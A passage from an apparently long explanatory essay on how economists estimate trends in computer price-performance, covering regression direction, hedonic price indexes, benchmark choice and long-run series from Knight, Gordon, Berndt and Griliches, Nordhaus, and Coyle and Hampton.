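The evidence suggests that larger computers had a substantially lower price per operation in the 1950s and 1960s, but that this discount was small or absent across the market of the early 1980s. Competition plausibly explains the change, since a manufacturer could no longer charge small customers a high price per operation once they could buy a minicomputer elsewhere. Shape of Code, however, considers the public data after Knight's too sparse for a reliable answer. It also notes that critics attributed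 some of the later findings to regression methods and noisy samples.

### Swapping the two variables

One of those problems affects every estimate of b. As Shape of Code's *uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* (2016) explains, least squares assumes that all the error is in the variable on the left of the equation. Regressing performance on cost therefore gives a different line from regressing cost on performance.

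If all the points lay exactly on a line, the two slopes would be reciprocals. When cost rises by 0.8% for each 1% of performance, performance should rise by 1.25% for each 1% of cost. With scattered points they are not reciprocals. Let r be the correlation between the two logarithms, and s(C) and s(P) the standard deviations of ln(cost) and ln(performance). Then:

- the slope of cost on performance is r × s(C)/s(P)
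- the slope of performance on cost is r × s(P)/s(C)
- the product of the two is r²

The product of the two slopes is 1 only if the correlation is perfect. If r² is 0.64 and the first slope is 0.8, the second is also 0.8. The first regression then indicates that large machines are cheaper per operation, while the second implies a b of 1/0.8, or 1.25, which would make them more expensive per operation.

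In *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, Jørgensen and Kitchenham found this contradiction in real data on software projects, where researchers ask whether effort rises more or less than proportionally with program size. Twelve earlier studies had regressed effort on size and found exponents from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of them found economies of scale, contrary to what many practitioners believed. Jørgensen and Kitchenham argued that regressing size on effort would most likely have led to the opposite conclusion, and they warned against using such exponents to judge economies of scale at all.

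Knight published enough detail to check his own slopes. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and it shows how closely two variables move together once the regression has allowed for the others. The squared correlation between cost and performance within periods is t²/(t² + d), where d is the number of machines minus the number of coefficients. Knight used a little over 120 machines and nine coefficients, so d is about 111. For scientific work, t is 30.4 and the squared correlation is 924/(924 + 111), or 0.89. Dividing Knight's slope by this figure gives the b that he would have found by regressing performance on cost:

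| | t-value | Squared correlation | b, cost on performance | b, performance on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 30.4 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Commercial | 15.4 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

When cost is regressed on performance, as Knight did, scientific performance rises as cost to the power 1.93. Regressing performance on cost gives 1.72. For commercial work the exponents are 2.18 and 1.48, so an arbitrary choice of direction determines whether the result is above or well below the 2 of Grosch's law. This casts doubt on the square in Grosch's law, but all four estimates of b are far below 1, so the choice of direction can't account for the discount for size in Knight's sample.

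### Errors in measured performance

Which direction is better depends on where the errors are. Knight's performance scores contain plenty of error, especially in the memory factor. Random errors in performance stretch the data sideways, making some machines look faster than they are and others slower, without any matching change in cost. The fitted line becomes flatter. If the errors are unrelated to true performance and to cost, the expected slope in a large sample is:

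**estimated b = true b × V/(V + E)**

V is the variance of true ln(performance) among machines of the same year, and E is the variance of the error. Regressing cost on performance always underestimates b, so a noisy performance measure exaggerates economies of scale. Regressing performance on cost overestimates b, because it attributes none of the scatter to cost. If the errors are random, the true b should therefore lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error. For Knight's trimmed sample, that range is 0.52 to 0.58 for scientific work and 0.46 to 0.67 for commercial work.

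An analyst who knows the size of the error can correct for it with an errors-in-variables regression. Shape of Code's *Modelling estimate/actual including uncertainty in the estimate* applies one to programmers' forecasts of how long tasks will take. An ordinary regression had shown a clearly curved relation, but allowing for uncertainty in the forecasts moves the exponent close to 1. This result depends on the assumed size of the correction, which came from a single experiment.

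The formula also suggests another explanation for the disagreement of the 1980s. Suppose that b is really 1, that true ln(performance) has a standard deviation of 2 across the whole market, and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Regressing cost on performance across the whole market then gives a slope of 4/(4 + 0.25), or 0.94. If the market is divided into narrow classes, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in true ln(performance), the error is as large as the spread, and the regression within each class gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. Even though large machines offered no discount anywhere, Grosch's law would appear to hold within each class but not across the market, which is the pattern Ein-Dor reported. Whether this happened in his data would depend on how noisy his measure was and how narrow his groups were.

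Some errors don't average out, such as those from a scoring formula that overweights memory. If fast machines also have large memories, the formula stretches the whole performance scale. Stretching ln(performance) by 10% lowers b by about 9%, whether cost is regressed on performance or performance on cost, so the true value can lie outside the range between the two estimates. Knight's trimming adds to this problem because it brought the estimates closer together than the full data would have.

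A change in b affects some rates more than others. If the logarithm of the typical machine's price rises by c a year, the basic model gives g = bm − c, and the fixed-budget rate is m − c/b. In Knight's list the average rent rose only from about $39 an hour in 1950–52 to about $48 in 1962, so c is close to zero and the fixed-budget rate is close to m whatever the slope. Raising the scientific b from 0.52 to 0.58 lifts the fixed-performance rate from 25% to about 29% a year but leaves the fixed-budget rate near 54%. Knight's fixed-budget rate of 55% is therefore less sensitive to b than his fixed-performance rate. In samples where prices climb steeply, as they have for Nvidia's fastest datacenter chips, the fixed-budget rate depends on b as well.

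## Separating the year from quality, age and market conditions

Knight's score combines a machine's speed and memory into one number, using weights he fixed before looking at any prices. If those weights are wrong, some of the quality difference between old and new machines is counted in the year effects. Economists instead entered each characteristic in the equation separately and estimated the weights from prices.

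Gregory Chow applied this method to mainframes in 1967. According to *Rapid Change in the Personal Computer Market* (Cohen 1988), he modeled the rent of a basic system using its multiplication time, memory access time and memory size. The equation accounted for 91% of the variation in rents and implied that the rent of a machine of given quality fell by 20.8% a year from 1960 to 1965.

### Several characteristics in one equation

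With two or more characteristics, x₁, x₂ and so on, the hedonic equation is:

**ln(price) = a + β₁ ln(x₁) + β₂ ln(x₂) + … + δ₁D₁ + δ₂D₂ + …**

Each β is the percentage by which the price rises when its characteristic rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The Ds are year dummies, as in Knight's regression, and e^δ is the price of a machine of fixed quality in that year, as a multiple of its price in the base year. The yearly fall in δ therefore corresponds to the fixed-performance rate g. Manufacturers also enter as dummies, as do features that a machine either has or lacks, such as a color monitor. The coefficient on an IBM dummy estimates how much more IBM charged for the same measured quality.

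In *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, Gordon (1990) refitted the equation to the new models in Chow's data for 1954–65. The coefficients were 0.54 for memory, −0.15 for access time and −0.07 for multiplication time. Suppose a new machine has twice the memory of an old one and half the access and multiplication times. In any one year, it should rent for 2^(0.54 + 0.15 + 0.07), or 1.69, times as much. If it actually rents for 20% more than the old machine did, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 29%, to 1.2/1.69, or 0.71, of what it was.

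Knight's scientific equation gives almost the same cost increase for this improvement. Doubling both speed and memory multiplies his score by 2^1.5, which multiplies the cost by 1.72. But the two equations divide the increase very differently between speed and memory. Doubling the memory alone raises the price by 45% in Chow's data but by 20% with Knight's weights. This division is uncertain because fast machines usually had large memories. Gordon dropped multiplication speed from his own equations for a similar reason. The division affects the estimated rate of progress only if memory and speed improve at different rates.

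### When models come and go

A price index has to deal with models that are on sale in one year but not in the next. Consider an invented market with three models:

| Model | Performance | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | $1,000 | $950 | not sold |
| Large | 16 | $4,000 | $3,800 | not sold |
| New | 4 | not sold | $1,200 | $1,200 |

In year 0, cost rises as the square root of performance, so a machine with a performance of 4 would have cost $2,000. The new model costs 40% less. The makers of the old models cut prices by only 5% and withdraw those models a year later.

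A matched-model index compares only models sold in both years. It falls by 5% in year 1 and not at all in year 2, because the one model sold in both years 1 and 2 kept its price. Buyers of the only remaining machine pay 40% less for a given performance, but the index misses most of that gain. The method assumes that competition immediately forces down the prices of old models until they offer the same value as new ones. When this doesn't happen, the index understates progress. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, identified a second reason for the same error. Models that are withdrawn tend to be those whose market value has fallen, so those that remain are a biased sample with unusually small price falls.

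A pooled time-dummy regression uses every model from every year and estimates one set of βs. In this market it gives a fall of 18.5% in year 1, which is the geometric average of two falls of 5% and one of 40%. The total fall reaches 40% by year 2, so stale prices delay the measured progress but do not erase it. The year 1 figure depends on how many old models the researcher includes, because each model counts equally regardless of sales. A sample restricted to new models would give the full 40% in year 1.

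Pooling also assumes that the βs stay the same throughout the period, and if they change, the index can err in either direction. Adjacent-year regressions need the βs to be stable for only two years at a time. The researcher fits a separate equation to each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the yearly price changes together. Stale prices affect the resulting index in the same way as the pooled one. Two years may also supply few machines, and Gordon warns that the coefficients can then jump erratically or even change sign.

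The imputation method uses the equation to estimate the price of a model in a year when nobody sold it. It estimates that the new model would have cost $2,000 in year 0, so its price fell by 40%. An analyst with sales figures can weight this fall by the model's average share of sales in the two years. If the new model has no sales in year 0 and 60% of sales in year 1, its weight is 30% and the whole index falls by 17%. The method can also estimate what a withdrawn model would have cost had it survived, which corrects for the selection that Pakes described. However, it assumes that a missing model would have sold at exactly the price on the fitted line. The index understates progress if new models have improvements that the equation leaves out, and overstates it if they lack something that owners of old machines valued, such as a large stock of compatible software.

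### Gordon's mainframes and minicomputers

Gordon built an index for 1951 to 1984 from a published compilation covering roughly 100 models up to 1979 and hardware data from Computerworld magazine for 1977 to 1984. He used only new models because old ones often remained on sale at poor value, and he reasoned that including them would make the measured rate depend on their share of each year's sample. An index of new models follows the technological frontier, but converting total computer sales into constant dollars requires data on old models too.

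To decide which years to pool, Gordon began with equations for three years at a time, then merged them into longer periods when a statistical test found no significant change in the coefficients. The same test rejected pooling mainframes with minicomputers. Pooling them anyway greatly exaggerated IBM's price premium. With both types in one equation for 1969–79, the IBM dummy had a coefficient of 1.25, which implies that IBM charged about three and a half times as much as its rivals for the same quality. For mainframes alone, the coefficient was 0.30, a premium of about 35%.

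The final index fell from 133,666 in 1951 to 100 in 1984, or 19.6% a year. (Gordon reports 21.8%, which is the yearly change in the logarithm.) An earlier version of the index, in *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices* (Gordon, 1987), combined the data sources differently and gave 19.8%. The pace varied. Converted to yearly falls, the rates were about 20% from 1954 to 1965, 12% from 1965 to 1977 and 23% from 1977 to 1984.

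The slow price decline in the middle period conflicted with other research. Triplett's survey put the quality-adjusted price in 1972 at 15% of its 1965 level, while the IBM mainframes in Gordon's data put it at about 34%. Gordon tested these figures against individual machines. IBM's 370-145 and 370-155 of 1972 had an average commercial score of 825 on Knight's formula, almost the same as the 810 of the 360-65 of 1965, and their average price was 48% of the older machine's, a fall of about 10% a year. Gordon found it inconceivable that anyone could compare the two families and arrive at 15%. His check is persuasive for IBM, which took about 70% of mainframe revenue in the late 1960s, although Knight's formula was by then several years old.

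Another of Gordon's checks shows how a badly chosen variable can distort a hedonic index. The IBM 370-148 of 1977 cost 48% as much as the 370-155 of 1972, but had 87% of the memory and half the speed. An equation with ordinary measures of memory and speed put its quality at 69% of the older machine's, so the quality-adjusted price had fallen by 30%. When Gordon added variables for the type of memory chip, they raised the predicted price of the 370-148 so much that the equation put its quality at two and a half times that of the faster 370-155, and the fall became 81%.

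### The official index of 1986

For more than two decades, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed. A dollar spent on computers in 1984 counted as the same real investment as one spent in 1964. The BEA dropped this assumption after working with researchers at IBM, led by Rosanne Cole, and released its first quality-adjusted computer index in 1986. The index went back only to 1969, and the accounts still treated earlier prices as fixed.

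The IBM researchers studied processors, disk drives, printers and displays separately. For processors from 1972 to 1984, their regression index fell by 19.2% a year and their matched-model index by 8.5%, according to Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000), in *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers*. Over 12 years, those rates compound to a 13-fold and a threefold fall. Cohen gives an even smaller fall for the matched models, 3% a year. Two other regression indexes in the IBM study, which used the coefficients differently, fell by 17.6% and 17.8%, so the choice between regression and matched models affected the result far more than the choice of regression method.

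The invented market illustrates the cause of this gap. Ellen Dulberger, one of the IBM researchers, found that when models with new technology appeared, older ones went on selling for a time at higher quality-adjusted prices. Stephen Oliner later found similar premiums on old models in the asking prices for used IBM mainframes, which makes it less likely that Dulberger's figures were just list prices that nobody paid.

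The index on which the BEA based its official series also covered peripherals, whose prices moved more slowly, and it fell by 13.8% a year from 1972 to 1984. Much of this fall disappeared in the national accounts. Gordon pointed out in a 1987 paper that the official computer index fell by 13.1% a year from 1969 to 1982, while the deflator for office, computing and accounting machinery as a whole fell by only 3.5%. That deflator even rose by 157% between 1957 and 1971, although its computer component fell by 29% and the rest rose by only 8%. This happened because computers had no weight in 1957 but had gained some by 1971, when their price was still several times its level in the base year, 1982, and so pulled the average up. Gordon recommended updating the weights regularly and concluded that weighting was by far the largest source of difference between his deflator for this equipment and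 the official one.

### Year, age and vintage

Personal computers changed even faster than mainframes. Berndt and Griliches (1993), in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, analyzed 1,265 observations from 1982 to 1988, each a model's list or discount price in a given year. The average new model cost about $3,600 in 1982 and $3,500 in 1988, but had 11 times as much memory and more than three times the clock speed. The regression included memory, clock speed, hard-disk capacity, the numbers of floppy drives and expansion slots, and dummies for processor type, portability, manufacturer and discount sellers. In their main equation, the price of a computer of given quality fell by 28.7% a year relative to consumer prices, so each constant dollar bought about 40% more quality every year.

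Of these observations, 543 were of models that had already been on the market for one to three years. This let Berndt and Griliches ask whether a price depends on the year of sale, on the model's age, or on its vintage, meaning the year of its introduction. The three are linked by an identity:

**year = vintage + age**

The year of sale equals a model's vintage plus its age, so no two machines can differ in only one of the three. A 1986 model on sale in 1988, for example, must be two years old. Suppose that the logarithm of price falls by 0.30 a year. Then −0.30 × year can also be written as −0.40 × year + 0.10 × vintage + 0.10 × age. In the first version, market prices for a given quality fall by 0.30 a year. In the second, they fall by 0.40 a year, but each new vintage has hidden improvements worth 0.10, and each year of age adds a premium of 0.10. Both versions predict the same price for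 every machine, so more data would not help to choose between them.

Researchers therefore have to leave something out, and the choice changes what the other coefficients mean. When Berndt and Griliches used year and age dummies, models that were one, two and three years old cost 13%, 17% and 35% more than new ones with the same characteristics. When they used vintage and age dummies instead, models of those ages cost 22%, 44% and 58% less than when they were new. The results are consistent because the first equation compares old and new models in the same year, while the second follows models of one vintage as they age. Older models got cheaper, but the price of new models with the same characteristics fell faster.

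The premium on old models could mean that their prices were stale, or that the models that survived were better in ways the data did not record, such as service or compatible software. Among discount sellers, the premium was small and statistically insignificant. This fits stale list prices, but Berndt and Griliches point out that discounters may also have chosen which models to stock, leaving little further selection by age.

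The standard equation, with year and age dummies, assumes that the listed characteristics capture all the differences in quality between vintages. To test this, Berndt and Griliches added vintage dummies, leaving out two instead of the usual one because of the identity. The added dummies were statistically significant and reduced the unexplained variation in prices by almost 5%. When Berndt and Griliches let the coefficients on the characteristics change over time, the reduction was less than 1.5%. But the test can detect only vintages that depart from a steady trend. If each vintage improved on the last by 5% in ways the characteristics missed, the model would still pass, and the true yearly fall in price would be about 32% instead of 29%.

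Berndt and Griliches calculated several indexes from the same data:

| Method | Yearly fall in price relative to consumer prices, 1982–88 |
|---|---|
| Year and age dummies | 28.7% |
| Vintage and age dummies | 26.1% |
| New models only | 30.2% |
| Three overlapping regressions | 30.1% |
| Coefficients with a time trend | 33.6% |
| Imputation, weighted by sales | 28.2% |

The frontier again moved somewhat faster than the whole market. A forecaster who expects buyers to choose the newest hardware should use the rate for new models, provided the sample contains enough of them. The first and last rows also agree, which suggests that the lack of sales weights had little effect on the estimate for the whole period, though individual years differed.

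In the sales-weighted index, the quality-adjusted prices of continuing models fell by 30.6% a year, while those of entering models fell by 24.9%. One would expect the opposite if new models brought better value. In a comment published with the paper, Cole attributed the result to the use of clock speed as a measure of performance. IBM's PS/2 Model 80 had a clock about 3.4 times as fast as the older PC/XT's but ran common office programs 6.6 to 9 times as fast. The equation therefore understated the performance of the newest machines. The economist William Nordhaus also criticized hedonic indexes for using components of performance, such as clock speed and memory, instead of performance itself.

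Although Cole had led IBM's hedonic study, she was not convinced that hedonic methods were better for microcomputers. She preferred matched models, as long as statisticians updated the sample often enough to keep it representative. The evidence for 1982–87 partly supports her, since Gordon's small matched-model index fell by 26% a year in real terms and the hedonic indexes for list prices by about 28%. Later results are less favorable to her view. Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, in *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s*, found that from 1989 to 1992 the average price fell by about 11% a year, a matched-model index by about 20%, and hedonic indexes by nearly 30%. Yearly matching discarded almost the whole market, because only 8% of the 1989 models were still on sale unchanged in 1990.

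### Drifting coefficients and markups

Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport tested whether the coefficients were stable over time, using 9,042 observations of personal computers from 1976 to 1999. For desktops from 1987 onwards, they rejected equal coefficients in 11 of the 12 pairs of neighboring years, so even adjacent-year regressions, which require stability for just two years, were too restrictive. A 1% increase in a desktop's memory added 0.69% to its price in the early 1980s but only 0.20% in the late 1990s.

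When the coefficients change from year to year, the lines for different years aren't parallel, so there is no single rate of price decline. The price of a modest machine can fall faster than that of an advanced one. Berndt and colleagues therefore fitted a separate equation to each of the two years being compared and used both to price the same machine. The result depends on which machine they chose. From 1994 to 1999, prices fell by 40% a year for the average desktop of the earlier year and by 24% for that of the later year. Over the whole period from 1976, the total fall was about 4,200-fold by the first method and 600-fold by the second. The pooled regression gives a figure between them, about 1,700-fold, which doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of machine.

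Pakes explained why economists should expect the coefficients to drift. A price is the production cost plus the seller's markup, which depends on what rivals offer and on which customers want which features. The β on memory therefore measures neither the cost of an extra megabyte nor its value to the user. When a competitor introduces a similar machine, the markup on the shared features shrinks and the coefficients change, even if technology and tastes have not. On this view, there is no reason to hold the coefficients constant, as the time-dummy method does. If competition intensifies across the whole market, prices fall at every level of quality, and the estimated year effects include this fall as though it were technical progress.

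A price index does not need to separate costs from markups, because it measures what buyers pay for given characteristics, and a lower markup benefits them as much as a lower cost. Berndt and colleagues interpret their coefficients this way, as the joint outcome of decisions by buyers and sellers. This reasoning works for inflation statistics but is weaker for forecasts of technology, because markups cannot shrink forever and may rise again.

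Drift in the coefficients does not always affect a time-dummy index much. In Berndt and Griliches's data, the sales-weighted index fell by 28.2% a year with one set of coefficients for 1982–88 and by 28.0% with three. The effect can be larger, as the gap between 24% and 40% in the late 1990s shows.

Pakes kept hedonic indexes but proposed fitting the equation anew for each period and using it to value the models that enter or leave. In his study of personal computers, the hedonic index fell steeply every year, while the matched-model indexes did not fall on average. The version he thought worked well compares the prices of current machines with the prices that the previous period's equation predicts for them. A statistical agency can calculate this version without waiting to estimate a new equation, which helps when it has to publish every month.

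Characteristics missing from the data remain a problem for any of these methods. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* cites Benkard and Bajari's argument that such omissions can bias a standard hedonic index upward, making prices appear to fall more slowly than they did.

### Why the producer price programme avoids time dummies

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices directly from manufacturers for its Producer Price Index. According to Holdway's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, around 2000 about 30 companies reported the prices and specifications of 121 computer products each month, including 37 desktop models. A regression equation for desktops could easily need 20 or more characteristics, so this sample was far too small.

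The BLS therefore gathered a second set of data from manufacturers' websites. For June 1999 it had 685 desktop configurations, all from about the same time, so a regression on them needs no year dummies. The BLS said it used a single date because its resources were limited and because the characteristics that define a computer change rapidly. Pooling several years would have meant fitting one equation to machines with different features, and assuming that a megabyte of memory was worth as much in the first year as in the last.

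The BLS uses this equation only to value changes in the products that companies report, not to produce a price index. In Holdway's example, a $1,500 computer gains 32 megabytes of memory, its price stays the same, and the manufacturer cannot say what the memory cost. The June 1999 equation, which relates price to characteristics without logarithms, values memory at $1.686 per megabyte, or $53.95 for the upgrade. The adjusted price is $1,446.05, a fall of 3.6%. Without the adjustment, the index would have shown no change.

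The BLS updated the desktop equation every quarter, which limited the effect of drifting coefficients. It could not rely on matching identical models, because a desktop in the sample typically lasted only about three months before its specification changed. But the method shares a weakness with matched models: if a company outside the sample introduces a much cheaper machine, the index reflects it only when the companies in the sample respond or the BLS draws a new sample.

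## What counts as performance, and the record since 1850

A regression of cost on performance can be no better than its measure of performance. Engineers have used four main measures: the time a machine takes to execute one instruction, a weighted average of instruction times, the time it takes to run whole programs, and its theoretical peak speed.

### From single instructions to whole programs

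Early studies often used the time for one addition or multiplication to measure performance. In the instruction counts that Triplett cites, additions made up 13% to 25% of the instructions in real programs and multiplications 5% or 6%, so this measure leaves out most of a computer's work. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is also a flawed measure, because an instruction that takes one cycle on one design may take several on another.

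Instruction mixes such as Knight's largely avoid these problems. The best-known, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), was designed for IBM machines, and the writer Edward Lias estimated its error on other designs at 10% to 30%. Mixes also leave out much of software's effect, and they cover memory and storage only if the researcher adds them, as Knight did.

A benchmark times complete programs, so its score reflects the processor, the memory and the compiler. Its weakness is the choice of programs. The 2000 version of the SPEC suite, maintained by a consortium of computer makers, included chess, weather modeling and quantum physics, and gave every program equal weight, whatever its importance to buyers. Scores also depend on the programming language. According to *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s*, the Fortran version of the Whetstone benchmark gave higher scores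 than the Algol version, which would have encouraged manufacturers to quote the Fortran results.

Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Researchers can calculate it for any chip without running a test, but it leaves out the time spent waiting for data. For AI chips, it also depends on the number format.

No score includes the value of tasks that a new machine can do but an old one could not. Triplett's example is the simulation of airflow, which largely replaced wind-tunnel tests. He argues that users have gained most from such new uses, and every measure understates progress in that respect.

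### How well the scores agree

For his Shape of Code post, Jones collected four kinds of score for 1,111 computers. Any two kinds had about 20% of their machines in common, and the two sets of scores formed a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales. Different scores therefore rank computers similarly, but they can grow at different rates if the slope of that line is not 1. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found in 2008 that a computer's FLOP/s rose as its MIPS to the power of 0.89. At that rate, FLOP/s rises only about 220,000-fold when MIPS rises a millionfold.

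A comparison of two office benchmarks shows the same problem over a short period. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) examined 30 personal computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999. The logarithms of the two scores had a correlation of 0.96, yet performance per dollar improved by 46% a year on one benchmark and 27% on the other. Eleven months is too short to estimate either rate well. Even over a longer period, though, a high correlation would not ensure similar rates, because it can come mostly from differences between fast and slow machines of the same date.

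### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus's main aim was to measure progress from hand calculation to the PCs of 2006. He collected data on 253 devices and defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. To put early machines on this scale, he used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which divides the information in an operation by the average time it takes:

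**power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)**

Memory and word length are measured in bits. A five-digit number contains 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus credits hand calculation with 3.32 bits of memory, or one digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3, or 16.0. The average time is (49 + 80)/8, or 16.1 seconds, so the person's power is almost exactly 1.

For machines that could not multiply, Nordhaus assumed repeated addition. From the mid-1940s he relied on Knight's scores, and for later machines on MIPS and benchmarks. The VAX 11/780, conventionally rated at 1 MIPS, has about 150 million units of power. To check the whole chain, he ran many additions and multiplications on a 1.7 GHz Dell PC. Moravec's formula rated the PC at 470 billion units, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The links between measures therefore seem sound for arithmetic,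 though the later benchmarks test much more than that.

The evidence on early devices is thin. The calculator company Burroughs reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its machine. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on the addition problems, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan took 120. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates of a single machine's performance differed by up to a factor of three.

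Nordhaus calculated the cost of a computation by dividing a machine's hourly cost by the number of computations it performs in an hour. He assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation, and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year in capital, or 10 cents an hour, to which he added operating costs. For hand calculation, the cost is the clerk's wage. A million computations at one per second take 278 hours, and Nordhaus puts their cost at $458 in 2006 dollars, which implies a wage of about $1.65 an hour.

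Operating costs can exceed capital costs. In the appendix to an earlier draft, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), capital accounts for 96% of the cost of a computation on the ENIAC of 1946 but only 37% on a Dell PC of 2002. His series includes both kinds of cost, whereas most of the regressions described so far use only the purchase price.

From 1850 to 2006, computing power per machine rose 2.05 trillion times. The computing that a constant dollar bought rose 7.1 trillion times, and the computing that an hour's wages bought rose 73 trillion times, because real wages grew about tenfold. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.)

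These totals depend heavily on how the scale is built. The 2002 draft rates a 1.7 GHz Dell at 75 billion times the speed of hand calculation, and the 2007 paper puts a Dell with the same clock speed at 410 billion. But over a century and a half, this fivefold revision changes the yearly growth rate by only about one percentage point.

### Growth rates by period

Nordhaus regressed the logarithm of the cost of computing on time and allowed the slope to change every ten years from 1945. He reports yearly changes in the natural logarithm, which convert as follows:

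| Period | Yearly gain in computing per constant dollar | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 57% | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 53% | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 44% | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 24% | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 110% | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 46% |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A test for the date of the break gave 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical parts, but neighboring years fit almost as well. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, described much faster progress before the war, with calculation a thousand times as fast as manual methods by 1940. Nordhaus found a gain of perhaps tenfold, and his figure is more credible because he had checked Moravec's data against original sources and found some of it inaccurate.

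After 1945, the only statistically clear change is the acceleration in 1985. Nordhaus could not explain the slower progress before it, and the dates of the slowdown depend on where he placed the breaks between periods. His draft, which lets the growth rate change at the start of each decade, shows slow growth of about 30% a year throughout 1960–80. In the final version, growth is 44% a year in 1965–75 and slowest in 1975–85. The rate for any one decade is therefore much less certain than the average since 1945, which is about 57% a year.

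All these rates are ratio trends, so they also reflect changes in typical machine size. According to the draft's appendix, IBM's 360/65 of 1965 had 560 times the power of its small 1130 for 50 times the price, which implies a scale exponent of about 0.6. In 1977, IBM's 370/148 had 220 times the power of an Apple II for 540 times the price, which implies an exponent of about 1.2. By around 2002, an IBM supercomputer cost roughly ten times as much per operation as an IBM personal computer.

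Such pairs are weak evidence, especially because Nordhaus did not score all the machines by the same formula, but they fit the earlier finding that the discount on large computers disappeared. If it did disappear, the spread of small machines would have held back the ratio trend at first and raised it later. That could explain part of the slow period and the acceleration that followed.

### Do official indexes understate progress?

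After adjusting for general inflation, Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing fell by 44% a year from 1990 to 2002, while the BEA's price index for personal computers fell by only 25% a year from 1990 to 2004. Nordhaus attributed part of this gap to the official indexes' use of components instead of measured performance. For example, the BLS's 1999 equation for desktops included clock speed but no benchmark score. An index based on components is accurate only if component prices reflect how much each part contributes to what users want.

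Paul Chwelos compared performance-based and component-based price indexes using data on laptops from the 1990s. His index fell by 39.6% a year when he measured performance with benchmarks and by 39.3% when he used technical specifications. Triplett cautions that Chwelos's specifications were unusually detailed, including cache memory and chip generation, so a cruder equation might do worse. Even so, the result shows that a component-based index can match a performance-based one. Both versions fell much faster than the official index, as did the indexes in other academic hedonic studies. Official statistics therefore probably understated progress in personal computers, but more because of their particular data and equations than because they valued components.

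The choice of tasks probably explains part of the remaining gap between Nordhaus's estimate and those of the academic studies. From 1992 to 2002, performance per constant dollar rose by 86% a year on Nordhaus's measure but by 68% on WorldBench, a test based on ordinary PC programs. Another likely cause is that a computer contains much more than a processor. In late 2005, the Intel processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The price of the rest, including the disk drives, case and installed software, probably fell more slowly.

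A third cause is that hedonic indexes hold quality fixed, while Nordhaus's ratio trend includes the discount for size. This explains most of the gap in the early decades. The mainframe price series that Triplett reports fell 19% a year from 1953 to 1965, close to the 20% fall at fixed performance in Knight's scientific equation. Nordhaus, who used Knight's scores, found a 53% annual gain for 1955–65, close to the 51% ratio trend from Knight's equation.

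### Processors and cloud computing since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using SPEC benchmark scores and the prices of central processing units (CPUs). SPEC replaces its programs every few years, so they linked the versions through machines tested on both. For example, one Cisco server scored 9.86 on the 2017 version and 83 on the 2006 version, so they multiplied every 2017 score of that type by 83/9.86.

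SPEC publishes separate scores for whole-number (integer) and floating-point work, and for speed and throughput. Speed is the time to finish one task. Throughput is the number of tasks finished in a given time, and it gives more credit to modern chips with many cores, which are separate processing units on one chip. Coyle and Hampton's paper gives its yearly rates as changes in the base-10 logarithm multiplied by 100, which makes them look much smaller than Nordhaus's. Converted to ordinary percentages, they are:

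| Measure | Yearly fall in cost, 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, integer throughput | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| CPU, integer speed | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| CPU, floating-point throughput | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| CPU, floating-point speed | 30% | 17% | 15% rise |
| CPU average | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| GPU peak speed (from 2006) | – | 28% | 17% |

The measured fall in cost depends heavily on the benchmark. From 2000 to 2022, the cost of integer work fell about 540-fold when measured by throughput but only about 22-fold when measured by speed. A web company that serves many users at once gets close to the 540-fold gain, while someone waiting for a single program that can't be divided among cores gets the 22-fold gain.

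Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in cost has slowed only since the mid-2010s, but in their own CPU results it also slowed significantly after 2005 on three of the four measures. An earlier slowdown makes sense, because around 2004 engineers could no longer fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption, and clock speeds stalled. The regression also doesn't date the later slowdown precisely, since Coyle and Hampton chose the breakpoints of 2005 and 2015 themselves, the second partly to space the periods evenly. The rise in the cost of floating-point speed after 2015 may partly reflect market conditions, namely demand from AI and shortages during the pandemic.

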